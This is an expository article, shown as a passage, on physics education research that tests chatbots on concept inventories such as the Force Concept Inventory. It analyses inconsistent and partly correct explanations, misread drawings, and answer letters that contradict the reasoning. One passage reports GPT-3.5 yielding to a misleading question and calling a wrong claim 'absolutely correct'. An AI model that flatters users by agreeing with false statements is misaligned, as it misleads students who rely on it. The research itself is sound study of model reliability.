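# Inconsistent physics explanations from language models, and what they mean for tutoring

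## What an expert explanation in physics is and how tests look for it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. They answer physics questions in good textbook English, and their explanations are often right. Some are only partly right. They contain a claim that no physicist would make, or they conflict with what the same model writes about the next question. Physics education researchers had spent decades using tests to study how students explain force and motion, and they gave the same tests to chatbots soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The quality of these explanations matters because many university students now study with chatbots.

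In one test item, for example, a pendulum bob swings on a rigid rod while the whole apparatus is in free fall, and the task is to identify the bob's path as seen by someone falling alongside it. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave this item to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 thirty times in the winter of 2025–26, with extended reasoning switched off. The model chose the correct answer, uniform circular motion, in 18 runs. In the other 12, it described the drawing correctly, then wrote that the centripetal acceleration (the inward acceleration that keeps a body on a circle) "cannot be sustained", concluded that the bob would move in a straight line, and chose "parabolic motion" as "the closest description".

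For an observer who falls with the pendulum, gravity drops out, but the rod still pulls the bob inward, at right angles to its motion. The bob therefore keeps its speed and changes direction, so it moves in a circle. It would move in a straight line only if no force acted on it, which would require it to come off the rod. The parabola is also wrong, because it requires a steady acceleration in one direction, such as gravity would supply, and it contradicts the straight line that the answer had just arrived at.

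### Expert-like and partly correct explanations

An explanation is expert-like if it contains no claim a trained physicist would reject and follows from principles its writer applies consistently. It is partly correct if it names relevant principles or reaches the right answer, but contains at least one false claim or invalid step. The 12 pendulum answers are partly correct at best. A physicist can check a single text for false claims, but needs answers to several questions to see whether the writer applies a principle consistently.

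What a physicist would reject depends on the concept. For force, diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly (2004), in *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force*, spelled out what an expert has to get right:

- When a force exists. A physicist says that a table pushes up on a book lying on it; most novices deny this.
- How large it is, at least roughly, compared with other forces.
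- What sort of thing it is. For a physicist a force acts between two bodies. Novices often treat it as something that a thrown ball carries along and uses up.
- How several forces combine. They add as vectors, where a novice may let the bigger one simply win.
- What a force does. It determines acceleration, and novices tend to tie it to speed.

The pendulum answer goes wrong over existence, since it dismisses the pull of the rod.

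### How a language model writes an explanation

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, based on the question and what it has written so far. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Polverini and Gregorcic (2023), in *How understanding large language models can inform the use of ChatGPT*, compare this to auto-complete in e-mail. They gave an older model, GPT-3, the words "In physics, force is" and found that "interaction" was by far the most probable noun to come next. After "In law, force is", the most probable noun was "power", by a much smaller margin. The model learns these probabilities from a vast body of text. Further training, in which people rank sample responses, turns it into a chatbot that answers questions. It can reproduce Newton's laws word for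 word, but the same process can also produce fluent sentences that are false.

Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same question should yield the same text. Above zero, it draws a token at random after raising each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1. At T = 0.7, the value that Tufino and colleagues used, these become about 88% and 12%. At T = 2, they become about 67% and 33%. Even at 0.7, then, the program picks the less likely token about one time in eight, and all the later text continues from it. The same model can therefore give incompatible physics answers to the same question under the same settings. In 2023, ordinary ChatGPT users could not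 change the temperature, which OpenAI kept above zero.

Models can also write out intermediate steps before or along with the answer, called a chain of thought. Because each token depends on the text before it, these steps can affect the answer. In the pendulum study, researchers prompted each model to describe the drawing, derive the physics step by step, and then give a letter. This let them distinguish between misdescribing the picture (a visual error), misusing the physics (a reasoning error), and choosing a letter that did not follow from the model's own text (a coordination error). They classified only what the models wrote, not its faithfulness, which is how far the text reflects the computation behind the answer. Many newer models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. With this set to medium or high, GPT-5.2 got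 the pendulum item right every time.

### Concept inventories and their distractors

The pendulum item comes from a concept inventory, a validated multiple-choice test that checks whether someone understands the ideas of a subject and requires little or no calculation. The best known in physics is the Force Concept Inventory, which David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published in 1992. The 1995 version has 30 questions on force and motion, written in everyday language, and takes half an hour, according to *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)* on PhysPort, a website that collects physics tests for teachers.

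One question is about a truck that collides with a compact car. The options are that the truck exerts the larger force, that the car exerts the larger force, that neither exerts a force and the car crumples just because it was in the way, that only the truck exerts a force, and that the two forces are equal. The last is correct by Newton's third law. The other four are distractors, wrong options that test-writers usually model on common student mistakes. PhysPort's *Which mechanics research-based assessment should I use in my class?* notes that the inventory was the first published physics test to set Newtonian answers against common-sense alternatives taken from research on student thinking. About half its questions are based on an earlier test, which was developed from students' free responses. Later test-writers often get their distractors from think-aloud interviews, a step described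 in *The Benefits and Challenges of a Quantum Computing Concept Inventory* (2025).

Distractors of this kind attract people who lack the idea, which makes it harder to score well by elimination. They also make wrong answers informative. Wrong answers should cluster on one option if a misconception fits only that option, and scatter more if it fits several. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) uses this expectation to study a related test, the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation.

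A wrong choice on a multiple-choice test is weaker evidence of a particular misconception when it comes from a language model than from a student, so someone has to read the model's written answer to learn what went wrong. Models' wrong answers do cluster on particular options, as *Translating the Force Concept Inventory in the age of AI* (2025) found for one model, typically in questions that depend on a picture. But these need not be the options students tend to choose. Tufino and colleagues tested three models on a new 21-item inventory on relative motion, which was not online at the time, so the models are unlikely to have memorised it. All three beat the student average overall, but when a model got a question wrong, it often favoured a different wrong option from the students and chose it more consistently. Some of that contrast comes from the design, because the student spread reflects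 267 people answering once each, while the model spread reflects one system answering thirty times.

### Three kinds of consistency

Reading the text of an explanation also lets us judge its consistency, which has three senses. The first is consistency within an answer, which means that the statements in one response, including the final choice, do not contradict each other. The pendulum answer was inconsistent in this sense because it arrived at a straight line but chose a parabola. The second is consistency across repeats, which means that a model gives the same answer and explanation each time it is asked the same question afresh. GPT-5.2 was inconsistent in this sense because it chose a circle 18 times and a parabola 12 times.

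Consistency across items means applying a principle in the same way to different questions that depend on it. Someone who says that the truck and the car push on each other equally hard, but that a woman shoving a crate pushes harder than the crate pushes back, has applied Newton's third law only to the first case.

A model can have one of these without the others, and it can be consistent and wrong. In another item in the same inventory, a drone flies straight across a river while a boat passes along it. The question is whether the drone's speed is greater or smaller for a passenger in the boat than for a man sitting on a bridge. The two velocities are at right angles, so the passenger measures √(v² + u²), where v is the drone's speed and u the boat's. That is always greater than v. GPT-5.2 chose "impossible to determine" without the numbers all thirty times. It had misread the drawing and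 given the drone's path a component along the river. For a path at an angle α to the boat's course, the speed is √(v² + u² − 2uv cos α), which can be greater or less than v, so the chosen option does follow from the misreading. The coders found no fault in the physics or in the step from the reasoning to the chosen option. All thirty answers were internally consistent and agreed with one another, but they were wrong. More reasoning effort hardly helped. On the same item, Google's Gemini 3 Pro split its thirty answers 12, 12 and 6 among three options.

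A correct answer choice, like a consistent one, can hide problems in the reasoning. On a question about water in a container sliding down a rough slope, GPT-5.2 chose the right option once in thirty runs. In that run, it reasoned that the water surface tilts more steeply than the slope itself. This is impossible, because on a slope of angle θ with friction coefficient μ, the surface settles at θ − arctan μ to the horizontal, which is always less than θ. The model then misread the picture, which led it to the correct option. Researchers call a correct final answer that comes from faulty reasoning a false positive.

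### How consistent students are

Consistency across items does not guarantee truth either. A person who believed that every moving object carries a force that keeps it going could answer dozens of questions consistently and still get many wrong. Researchers have long disagreed about whether novices hold such consistent false beliefs.

In *The Changing Meanings of Force* (2002), Ioannides and Vosniadou reported interviews with 105 children aged 4 to 15 at a school in Thessaloniki. They showed each child 27 drawings of objects, at rest or moving, and asked which forces acted. By their count, 88.6% of the children used one of a small number of internally consistent meanings of force. Younger children thought force was a property of heavy objects, while older children thought objects acquired it when something set them moving. Ioannides and Vosniadou concluded that children hold a narrow but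 fairly coherent theory of the physical world, which they then have to reorganise when they learn physics at school.

diSessa and colleagues expected to find much the same when they put a condensed set of the questions to 30 American children and teenagers. Only 5 of the 30 fully matched any one of the meanings, all of them a loose category for subjects who mentioned gravity. Of the 21 who were past preschool, 4 changed their answer to an identical question later in the same interview. Further questions pulled the answers apart more. A ball whirling on a string and a ball running round inside a circular tube are equivalent in Newtonian terms, yet 12 of 18 subjects said that the forces differed. All six high-school students said that a block moves the way someone pushes it, and all six said that a yo-yo, gently pulled by its string, rolls the opposite way. (It rolls toward the pull.) On diSessa's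 view, novices have hundreds or thousands of small intuitions, such as "more effort begets more result", and different situations call up different ones.

Replications have narrowed the disagreement but have not explained its source. Clark, Menekse and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence*, review a series of studies that reused the questions in several countries. A first Turkish sample fell between the two original results, closer to the American one, and differences in coding did not seem to account for the gap. The two theories have since converged, and both now predict some coherence and some fragmentation. Students are therefore only a modest benchmark for chatbots, because inconsistency alone distinguishes both chatbots and novices from experts but not from each other. Comparing students and models on repeated questions is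 also imprecise, because a student may remember the earlier question, whereas a model that gets it in a new conversation has no record of it.

Researchers test whether a student's answers are coherent across items by asking the same thing in several forms. *Applying a resources framework to analysis of the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation* (2007) compares questions posed in words with questions posed in graphs, some of them about identical motions, and cites research in which students show less knowledge with graphs. Nieminen (2013), in *Representational Consistency and the Learning of Forces in Upper Secondary School Physics*, built a test of this kind with two colleagues. They took nine questions from the Force Concept Inventory and wrote each in three equivalent versions, using words and such forms as graphs, vector arrows or bar charts. A student earns two points for choosing corresponding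 options in all three versions, one point for two out of three, and none otherwise. The score ignores correctness, so a student who wrongly answers in words, arrows and bars that the truck exerts the larger force still earns both points.

Among 168 Finnish students in their first upper-secondary physics course, 11% were consistent in this sense before teaching and 42% after it. When the answers also had to be right, the figures were 0% and 11%. Nieminen also reports that when 104 students justified their choices in writing for part of the test, 92% of the correct choices came with a correct explanation. For those students, a correct choice was a fair guide to the reasoning behind it. Nobody can assume the same rate for a chatbot, so physicists have to read its explanations as well as mark its answers.

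## Experts reading single answers

The first physicists to study chatbot explanations read them by hand, a few at a time. Most of the explanations came from ChatGPT between late 2022 and early 2024, when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Those models are now several generations old and their scores are outdated; Tufino (2026) notes that performance was already improving rapidly in the early concept-inventory studies. The transcripts are still useful because they show, sentence by sentence, how a fluent explanation goes wrong.

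### A teddy bear at the top of its flight

A few weeks after ChatGPT came out, Gregorcic and Pendrill asked it for the acceleration of a thrown teddy bear at its highest point (*ChatGPT and the frustrated Socrates*, 2023). If we ignore the air, gravity is the only force on the bear from the moment it leaves the hand, so its acceleration is 9.8 m/s² downward at the top and everywhere else. ChatGPT gave that value in its first sentence, but in its second it wrote that the bear "would be experiencing no net force" at the top. Acceleration is net force divided by mass, so with no net force there would be no acceleration. ChatGPT then wrote that the bear begins to slow down once it reaches the top, but it slows all the way up. The answer ended by repeating the correct value.

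Gregorcic and Pendrill then tried Socratic dialogue, in which a teacher asks questions that lead students to find their own mistakes. They had little success because ChatGPT kept giving confident but wrong answers that contradicted each other. They concluded that it was not yet good enough to tutor physics students, or even to help them cheat, but that it reliably gave wrong answers that teachers could practise marking.

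dos Santos (2023), in *Enhancing Physics Learning with ChatGPT, Bing Chat, and Bard as Agents-to-Think-With*, put the same question to newer chatbots in May 2023. GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat answered correctly. Google's Bard gave zero, on the grounds that the bear is momentarily at rest. Students often make this mistake too, taking zero velocity to mean that the velocity is not changing. Bard's wrong answer at least agreed with its explanation, which ChatGPT's right answer had not.

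In a follow-up study, *ChatGPT as a tool for honing teachers' Socratic dialogue skills*, Gregorcic, Polverini and Sarlah (2024) asked GPT-4 the bear question in ten separate chats and got ten correct answers. They needed a harder problem, so they asked it to describe the velocity-time graph of a ball that falls, bounces and returns to its starting height. The slope of such a graph is the acceleration. With upward as positive, the slope is −9.8 m/s² both before and after the bounce, so the graph consists of two parallel downward-sloping lines with a jump between them. GPT-4 described nearly all of this correctly but gave the second line a positive slope.

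The researchers asked how, in that case, the velocity could ever reach zero at the top. GPT-4 acknowledged the inconsistency and corrected the slope with a sound explanation. When they then asked it to compare the two slopes, it repeated its original error that the slopes had opposite signs. They asked how this fitted with its earlier correction, and it gave the right account again. GPT-4 could therefore revise its reasoning when someone pointed out the flaw, which the 2022 version could not do, but it repeated the error at the next question. The first challenge also nearly revealed the answer, and only someone who already understood the graph could have asked it.

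The supplement to the same paper includes a conversation with GPT-3.5 from February 2024 that went worse. GPT-3.5 was asked which of two objects with equal kinetic energy but different masses has more momentum. Momentum is √(2mK), where m is the mass and K the kinetic energy, so the heavier object has more. GPT-3.5 chose the heavier object, but wrongly reasoned that equal kinetic energy means equal speed. Over the next nine prompts it switched to the lighter object, back to the heavier and then to the lighter again. Along the way it derived m₁/m₂ = v₂/v₁, which would make the two momenta equal, but concluded from this that the heavier object had more. It made the last switch after being asked, misleadingly, whether the heavier object would have less momentum because it was slower, which it called "absolutely correct". Its apologies evidently did not show that it had checked anything. Researchers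 have since tested more widely whether models give way when challenged.

Gregorcic and colleagues also had 17 trainee teachers in Sweden and Slovenia try this kind of questioning on GPT-3.5 in April 2023. Of the 21 dialogues that began with a wrong answer, the trainees brought 16 to a conclusion they judged satisfactory and gave up on the other five. These 21 dialogues averaged eight prompts. A learner who got the same wrong answers would have had less reason to question them.

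### West's grading of written explanations

A handful of dialogues cannot show how common such errors are. *AI and the FCI* (West, 2023) came closer by testing GPT-3.5 on 23 of the 30 questions in the Force Concept Inventory. GPT-3.5 could not read images, so West described the drawings in words for 13 questions, made small changes to the wording of six, left four unchanged and dropped the other seven. Each prompt asked for a letter and a brief explanation, which West graded separately. An explanation failed if it contained any error that a trained physicist would not reasonably make, even if the argument did not depend on that error.

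In February 2023, GPT-3.5 chose the right option 15 times, and ten of its 23 explanations passed. Another five, all for correct choices, were nearly right but contained at least one claim that no physicist would make. The other eight were far off. They used relevant terms in grammatical sentences, but the sentences did not follow from one another, and some of the conclusions contradicted the argument before them. A month later, GPT-4 chose the right option 22 times, and 20 of its explanations passed. The other three were nearly perfect.

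West soon added the seven missing questions and reported on all 30 in *Advances in apparent conceptual physics reasoning in GPT-4* (2023). GPT-3.5's number of correct choices stayed at 15.

| Questions | Model | Right choices | Expert-level explanations | Nearly right | Far off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | GPT-3.5 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| 23 | GPT-4 | 22 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| 30 | GPT-3.5 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
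| 30 | GPT-4 | 28 | 26 | 3 | 1 |

One in three of GPT-3.5's correct choices came with a false statement. Among Nieminen's Finnish students, the figure was about one in twelve, although West may have applied a stricter standard than Nieminen.

One of the five nearly right explanations concerned a rocket that drifts sideways through deep space until its engine starts to push it at right angles to its path. The question asks how its speed changes while the engine runs. GPT-3.5 correctly chose "continuously increasing", but wrote that the rocket "moves along a circular path". The path is a parabola, because the thrust keeps pointing the same way and is at right angles to the motion only at the first instant. If the rocket starts at speed v₀ and accelerates at a, its speed after time t is √(v₀² + a²t²), which increases with time.

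West calls this an unforced error, because the question did not ask about the path, and suggests that GPT-3.5 had picked up a strong association between perpendicular forces and circular motion. But the explanation also contradicted GPT-3.5's correct answer, since a rocket circling with its thrust at right angles to its motion would move at constant speed, like the pendulum bob.

In another question, someone swings a steel ball in a circle on a string, and the string breaks. The original drawing shows several possible paths. West thought describing one as "tangential to the circle" would turn the question into word association, and used compass directions instead, with the ball moving north when the string breaks. The correct answer is that the ball continues north in a straight line. GPT-3.5 correctly wrote at first that the ball would continue in a straight line tangential to its circle.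 It then wrote that "the tangential velocity of the ball will be directed to the east", and that gravity would pull the ball downward and so make it curve to the west. It chose the option in which the ball travels north and then curves west.

The ball moves along the tangent at every point of the circle, so "tangential" means north in this question. GPT-3.5 stated the general rule correctly but could not apply it to this case. West attributes this to physics texts, which often use "tangential" when discussing a ball leaving a circle but have no reason to favor any one compass direction. That is plausible, but the study doesn't test it. GPT-4 wrote that the ball would keep moving north because of its inertia.

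GPT-4's mistakes were smaller. It wrote that any forces on a lift moving at constant velocity "must come as equal and opposite pairs". The forces must add up to zero, but three forces can do that without any two being equal and opposite, as when a lift hangs from two cables. It called the rocket's motion "diagonal" after correctly identifying a curved path in the previous question. It was also marked wrong on a question about someone pushing a box across a floor, though its reasoning was defensible. It chose an option that would be right if air resistance mattered, its explanation fitted that choice, and it answered correctly when West told it to neglect air resistance.

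GPT-4 did much worse when a question did not sound like physics homework. West described racing toy vehicles off a dining table with a toddler, and asked whether the big truck landed further away than the little sedan because it was bulkier. GPT-4 answered that the truck's greater mass gave it more momentum, which carried it further. But toys that roll off the same table spend the same time in the air whatever their mass, so the one that leaves faster lands further away. GPT-4 had correctly answered the inventory's question about objects leaving a table. West tried only three such informal prompts and reports that other people got better answers with different wording, so this shows only that the failure could happen.

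### Correct theory, wrong application

Wheeler and Scherr (2023), in *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics*, found a similar gap between stating a principle and using it. ChatGPT's answers were consistent with an accurate grasp of the theory but often wrong about the particular system in the question. Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt give the figures in *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions*, a longer account that includes chemistry. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, averaged 51% over eight runs of the Force Concept Inventory, three of them with altered prompts. It scored 88% on questions about Newton's third law, 23% on kinematics (the description of motion) and 19% on Newton's second law. The percentages for the two laws are rough because each had only four questions, but the gap between them is wide. One reason may be that quoting the third law is enough to answer the question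 about the truck and the car, while second-law questions require a model to work out how a given force changes a given motion.

One of those questions is about a hockey puck that slides across frictionless ice and receives a sharp kick at right angles to its path. Velocities add as vectors, so a puck moving at 3 m/s that gains 4 m/s sideways ends up at 5 m/s. ChatGPT made a common student error and wrote that the new speed would be the "arithmetic sum" of the two, which would be 7 m/s in this example. In another response it treated the momentary kick as a lasting force that bends the path into a curve.

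As in West's transcript, ChatGPT wrongly assumed that the rocket moves in a circle. This time it concluded from that premise that the rocket's speed would be constant, and chose the wrong option. In West's transcript, it ignored what the premise implied and chose the right option. Someone who graded only the chosen letter would have given credit to the less coherent of the two answers.

GPT-4 made mistakes of this kind too. Dos Santos, playing a student, asked it about the forces on a roller-coaster cart at the top of a loop and suggested there might be an upward one. GPT-4 replied "Yes, exactly!" and called it the normal force (the push of the track), but two sentences later it said, correctly, that this force points downward there. It then explained that a slow cart needs the track to push on it and a fast one may not, which is backwards. When the cart is on the inside of the loop, the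 track supplies mv²/r − mg, where r is the loop's radius, so the push grows with speed. The principle GPT-4 was using, that gravity and the track together supply the force towards the centre, was correct.

West disagrees with Wheeler and colleagues about whether such errors resemble those of students. West found most of GPT-3.5's wrong explanations random or self-contradictory, whereas students' mistakes often have an internal logic. West also doubted that many first-year students imagine the rocket flying in circles. Wheeler and colleagues matched some answers to misconceptions from earlier research, and the match is good for adding speeds as plain numbers. But they also attributed the circling rocket to confusion with questions about rockets in orbit, and described some answers as verging on the surreal. Their own examples therefore support a mixed conclusion more than the one in their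 paper's title.

### Students and ChatGPT on the same problem

Earlier comparisons with students had looked at the content of their mistakes. In *Student and AI responses to physics problems examined through the lenses*, Sirnoorkar, Zollman and colleagues (2024) compared how students and a language model reason. They used recordings of 16 introductory students thinking aloud over one problem in 2018 and 2019, and gave the same problem to GPT-3.5 in 16 separate conversations. The problem is about the Gravitron, a fairground ride in which people lean against the inside wall of a spinning cylinder while the floor drops away. The cylinder has a radius of 4.6 m and turns at 3 radians per second, and the coefficient of friction is 0.2. The task is to determine whether anyone with a mass between 25 and 160 kg will slide down.

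The wall pushes each rider inward with a force N = mω²r, where ω is the rate of turning, which is 41.4 newtons per kilogram of body mass. Friction can provide an upward force of at most 0.2 times this, or 8.3 newtons per kilogram. Gravity pulls down with 9.8 newtons per kilogram, so every rider slides, whatever their mass.

The researchers coded each solution for signs of sensemaking (trying to close a gap in one's understanding) and mechanistic reasoning (explaining an effect by the things and processes that produce it). All 16 of ChatGPT's solutions showed every sign except recognition of a gap or inconsistency in one's own understanding, which 8 of the 16 students showed. One student drew the forces, realised that he could not account for one of them, tried angular momentum and then impulse, and gave up. On the version of the problem that did not specifically ask for a force diagram, every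 student drew a diagram, while three of ChatGPT's eight solutions included one. Sirnoorkar and colleagues conclude that the model's responses reflect "how physics is talked about" and the students' responses reflect "how physics is practiced".

The codes don't measure whether the physics is right, and the solution that the paper prints in full contains errors. ChatGPT set the wall's push equal to the rider's weight, which gives a maximum friction of 314 newtons for a 160 kg rider, against a weight of 1,568 newtons. It correctly concluded that the rider slides, but its calculation left out the rotation. By the same reasoning, riders would slide off any Gravitron with a friction coefficient below 1, however fast it turned. ChatGPT also wrote that friction points towards the centre of the ride and balances gravity, which a horizontal force cannot do. The researchers still credited all 16 of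 ChatGPT's solutions with seeking coherence between ideas, and only 10 of the students'.

The finding about gaps also depends partly on how the researchers collected the data. They counted pauses, puzzled questions and unfinished arguments as signs that someone had noticed a gap. A student thinking aloud produces plenty of these, whereas GPT-3.5 returned only a finished text.

### Graders make mistakes too

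Sirnoorkar and colleagues describe that solution's conclusion as incorrect, although the numbers in the problem confirm it. Dos Santos made similar slips, such as crediting ChatGPT with recognising that the teddy bear's acceleration at the top is zero. ChatGPT had written 9.8 m/s², and dos Santos rightly marks zero as wrong when Bard gives that answer.

Another of dos Santos's questions asks how fast a ball thrown upward at 20 m/s is moving at half its maximum height. The answer, 20/√2 or about 14.1 m/s, was not among the four options. GPT-4 worked this out and pointed out that the options might be faulty. Bard chose 10 m/s. It used the right formula, √(20² − 2 × 9.8 × 10), but gave its value as 10 instead of 14.3. dos Santos instead blames Bard for taking the height as 10 m, but that is about half of the 20.4 m the ball rises. Even someone who teaches the subject finds it hard to mark an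 explanation with several plausible steps.

West graded the answers alone, knowing that a language model had written them, and acknowledges that the grades were judgement calls. That knowledge could have lowered or raised the grades, since a sceptical grader may look for faults that would pass in a student's work, while an impressed one may read a vague sentence generously. Having several physicists grade a mix of student and chatbot explanations, without knowing which were which, would have shown how much it affected the grades.

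How the researchers chose their questions also limits the results. Gregorcic and colleagues looked for a problem that GPT-4 would fail, and told their trainees to find at least one that GPT-3.5 would fail. Their dialogues therefore show what happens to an error under questioning, but not how often errors occur. West's counts cover nearly a whole test, but West graded only one explanation per question. When West had GPT-3.5 answer the questions up to ten more times, about a third of its responses varied significantly. In the runs by Wheeler and colleagues, the standard deviation of the total score was 8.5 percentage points, or between two and three questions out of 30. If West had graded a different set of GPT-3.5's explanations, the split of 10, 5 and 8 would probably have been different.

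## The same question asked many times

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so a study that grades one answer per question partly measures luck. In early 2023, West found that GPT-3.5 changed some of its answers when they were regenerated. Later researchers sent each test item to a model 30 or 60 times, using a new chat each time so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones, and coded every response. Repeating the question shows how often the model is right, whether its wrong answers are the same, and whether its explanation changes while its answer stays the same.

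### Success rate, standard error and entropy

If a model answers an item correctly k times out of n, its success rate is p = k/n. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), estimates how far p is likely to be from the rate over unlimited attempts. GPT-5.2 got the falling-pendulum item right 18 times out of 30, so p is 0.6 and the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/30), or about nine percentage points.

The standard error is largest when p is one half, at 6.5 percentage points for 60 repeats and 9.1 for 30. Polverini, Melin and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations*, began with 60 repeats and halved the number for their second model because the extra precision did not justify the work. Some later researchers use only ten, where the standard error can reach 16 points, reasoning that models tend to answer an item either correctly every time or with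 the same wrong option.

The formula is unreliable when a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If a model fails 30 times out of 30, the standard error is zero, yet a model with a true success rate of 5% would also fail all 30 times in about one set of trials in five. Tufino and colleagues therefore report Wilson intervals, which still show uncertainty in such cases. With no successes, the upper end of the 95% interval is z²/(n + z²), where z is 1.96. After 30 failures out of 30, the true success rate could therefore plausibly be as high as about 11%.

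A success rate does not show how the wrong answers are spread over the options. Tufino and colleagues measure the spread of responses with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of responses with option i. Entropy is zero when every response is the same and highest when all the options are equally common, at 2 bits for four options.

GPT-5.2's answers to the pendulum item split 60/40 between two options. Their entropy is −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4, or about 0.97 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin. On the item about a drone crossing a river, Gemini 3 Pro's answers split 12, 12 and 6, which gives 1.52 bits. GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer to that item all 30 times, which gives 0 bits. Thirty correct answers would also give 0 bits, so entropy means little without the success rate.

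Tufino and colleagues compared entropies across all 21 items of their test and found that each model's answers were more concentrated than the students' (p < 0.005). This is limited evidence about errors, because the models answered many items correctly every time, and those items also have zero entropy. Answers to single items are better evidence. On a question about water in a container sliding down a frictionless slope, GPT-5.2 picked one wrong option in 28 of 30 runs, while 30% of students picked their most common wrong option.

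### GPT-4 on the Force Concept Inventory

Kieser, Wulff and colleagues (2023), in *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*, had GPT-4 take the Force Concept Inventory 14 times, with the drawings described in words. It averaged 83%. It answered 19 of the 30 questions correctly in every run, but always missed question 20, a comparison of two blocks' accelerations. In seven runs it got question 16 right, which is about a car pushing a broken-down truck at a steady speed. The correct answer is that the car and truck exert equal forces on each other.

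A year later, in *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics*, Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues (2024) uploaded pictures of the questions to GPT-4 instead, 40 times each. Their counts add up to 57% correct. GPT-4 again failed on question 20, with one correct answer in 40, but it got question 16 right every time, up from about half the time in the first study. The first team apparently worked in German, and the two teams probably used different versions of GPT-4. A standard error doesn't account for differences like these, because it covers only the chance in how a model picks its words.

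Aldazharova and colleagues also checked whether each answer letter matched the reasoning. In 1,200 responses, they found only one correct answer with wrong reasoning, but they found wrong answers with correct reasoning on 14 of the 30 questions. In all 40 responses to the question about a steel ball whose string breaks, GPT-4 explained that the ball would continue in a straight line along the tangent but picked the same wrong path from the drawing. It had answered correctly when West put the question in words.

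Most of the quoted replies open with the answer letter and then justify it. Because reasoning that comes after the letter cannot have guided the choice, some of the mismatches may come from the order of the reply and not from the drawing. In one run, when asked for the speed of a hockey puck after a sideways kick, GPT-4 first chose the arithmetic sum of the two speeds, then combined them with Pythagoras's theorem, and finally argued that the arithmetic sum was wrong.

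The one false positive came from a question in which a woman pushes a box across a floor at constant speed and then doubles her force. GPT-4 correctly chose a continuously increasing speed, but reasoned that the box's acceleration would double. The acceleration had been zero, so doubling it would leave it at zero. The box speeds up because friction no longer balances the push. GPT-4 got this question right in only 11 of 40 runs. In one of the other runs, it wrote that friction might grow as the box speeds up until the forces balance again, but friction on a box sliding across a floor does not increase with speed in this way.

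Repeating a question also shows how often a model makes a particular mistake. When asked 40 times which forces act on a ball moving through a curved, frictionless channel, GPT-4 answered correctly 18 times. In several of the other runs, it made the common student mistake of adding a force in the direction of motion, which it attributed to the ball's inertia. Someone who read only one answer might have concluded that GPT-4 had the misconception or that it did not, and either conclusion would have been wrong about half the time.

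### Kinematics graphs

In October 2023, the month ChatGPT first accepted pictures, Polverini and Gregorcic gave GPT-4 the same test 60 times, with 26 questions about graphs of position, velocity and acceleration (*Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*, 2023). GPT-4 averaged 42%, compared with 47% for 471 students in a remedial physics course.

The researchers coded 780 responses, half of the total, for faults in the description of the graph and, separately, for faults in the reasoning. The reasoning was free of faults in 70% of these responses, but the description was in only 31%. A faulty description multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 6.5, and faulty reasoning doubled them.

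A question about a lift shows the effect of the misreadings. It gives a graph of the lift's velocity and asks how far the lift travels in the first three seconds. The velocity rises steadily from zero to 4 m/s in that time, so the distance is the area of a triangle, ½ × 3 × 4 = 6 m. GPT-4 proposed the right method every time but reached the right answer in only 10% of runs. When Polverini and Gregorcic replaced the graph with a description in words, GPT-4 answered correctly in all 60 runs.

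GPT-4 went wrong on item 17 in another way. The item shows a horizontal velocity graph and asks for the best interpretation. Constant velocity means that the position increases uniformly, and 70% of students chose that option, making this their easiest question. GPT-4 chose it 5% of the time, although it always read the graph correctly. In a typical answer, it wrote that the velocity was not changing, but rejected the correct option, wrongly claiming that a uniformly increasing position requires a sloping velocity graph. It then wrote that a constant, non-zero acceleration would change the velocity. In the next sentence, it claimed that a constant velocity "indicates the object is moving with a constant, non-zero acceleration", and it chose that option. The two sentences contradict each other, and Polverini and Gregorcic call this behaviour quite atypical of students.

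Even among the 327 correct answers that Polverini and Gregorcic coded, fewer than half (157) had both a sound description and sound reasoning. In 72 of them, or 22%, the reasoning was faulty or missing. Aldazharova found only one false positive in 1,200 responses, and the coding rules probably explain much of the gap. Polverini and Gregorcic marked reasoning as faulty for any error in physics, mathematics or logic, and even for an incomplete statement.

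### Electricity and magnetism

Polverini and colleagues next used the Brief Electricity and Magnetism Assessment, a concept inventory in which 30 of the 31 items include a picture. They uploaded screenshots to GPT-4 in April 2024 and to its successor GPT-4o a month later, with no other prompt. GPT-4 chose the right letter 50% of the time and GPT-4o 60%. A sample of 12,214 university students had averaged 53%.

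In 27% of GPT-4's responses and 11% of GPT-4o's, the letter did not match the answer stated in words. For example, a model might conclude that a force points to the left and then give the letter of an arrow that points somewhere else. The researchers therefore scored every response again, using the answer stated in words and ignoring the letter. GPT-4's score rose to 61% and GPT-4o's to 67%.

Scores on some single items changed much more than the averages did. On one item, GPT-4 scored 0% by letter and 100% by meaning, because it always worked out the right answer but gave the wrong letter. On another, its score fell by 40 points, because it had misread the picture and mostly chosen the correct letter by accident. GPT-4o always described correctly what a voltmeter graph should look like, but failed to pick that graph from the six options. Scoring by meaning better reflects the physics in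 an explanation, but a student who reads the whole response still has to deal with the letter that contradicts it.

To find out what went wrong, two coders read all 420 of GPT-4o's responses to the 14 items on which it did worse than its average. They looked for three types of error, and a response could contain more than one:

- Misreading the picture, in 32% of responses. GPT-4o often put a marked point in the wrong place or misdescribed a circuit.
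- Stating a law or rule wrongly, or deriving a false consequence from it, in 14%.
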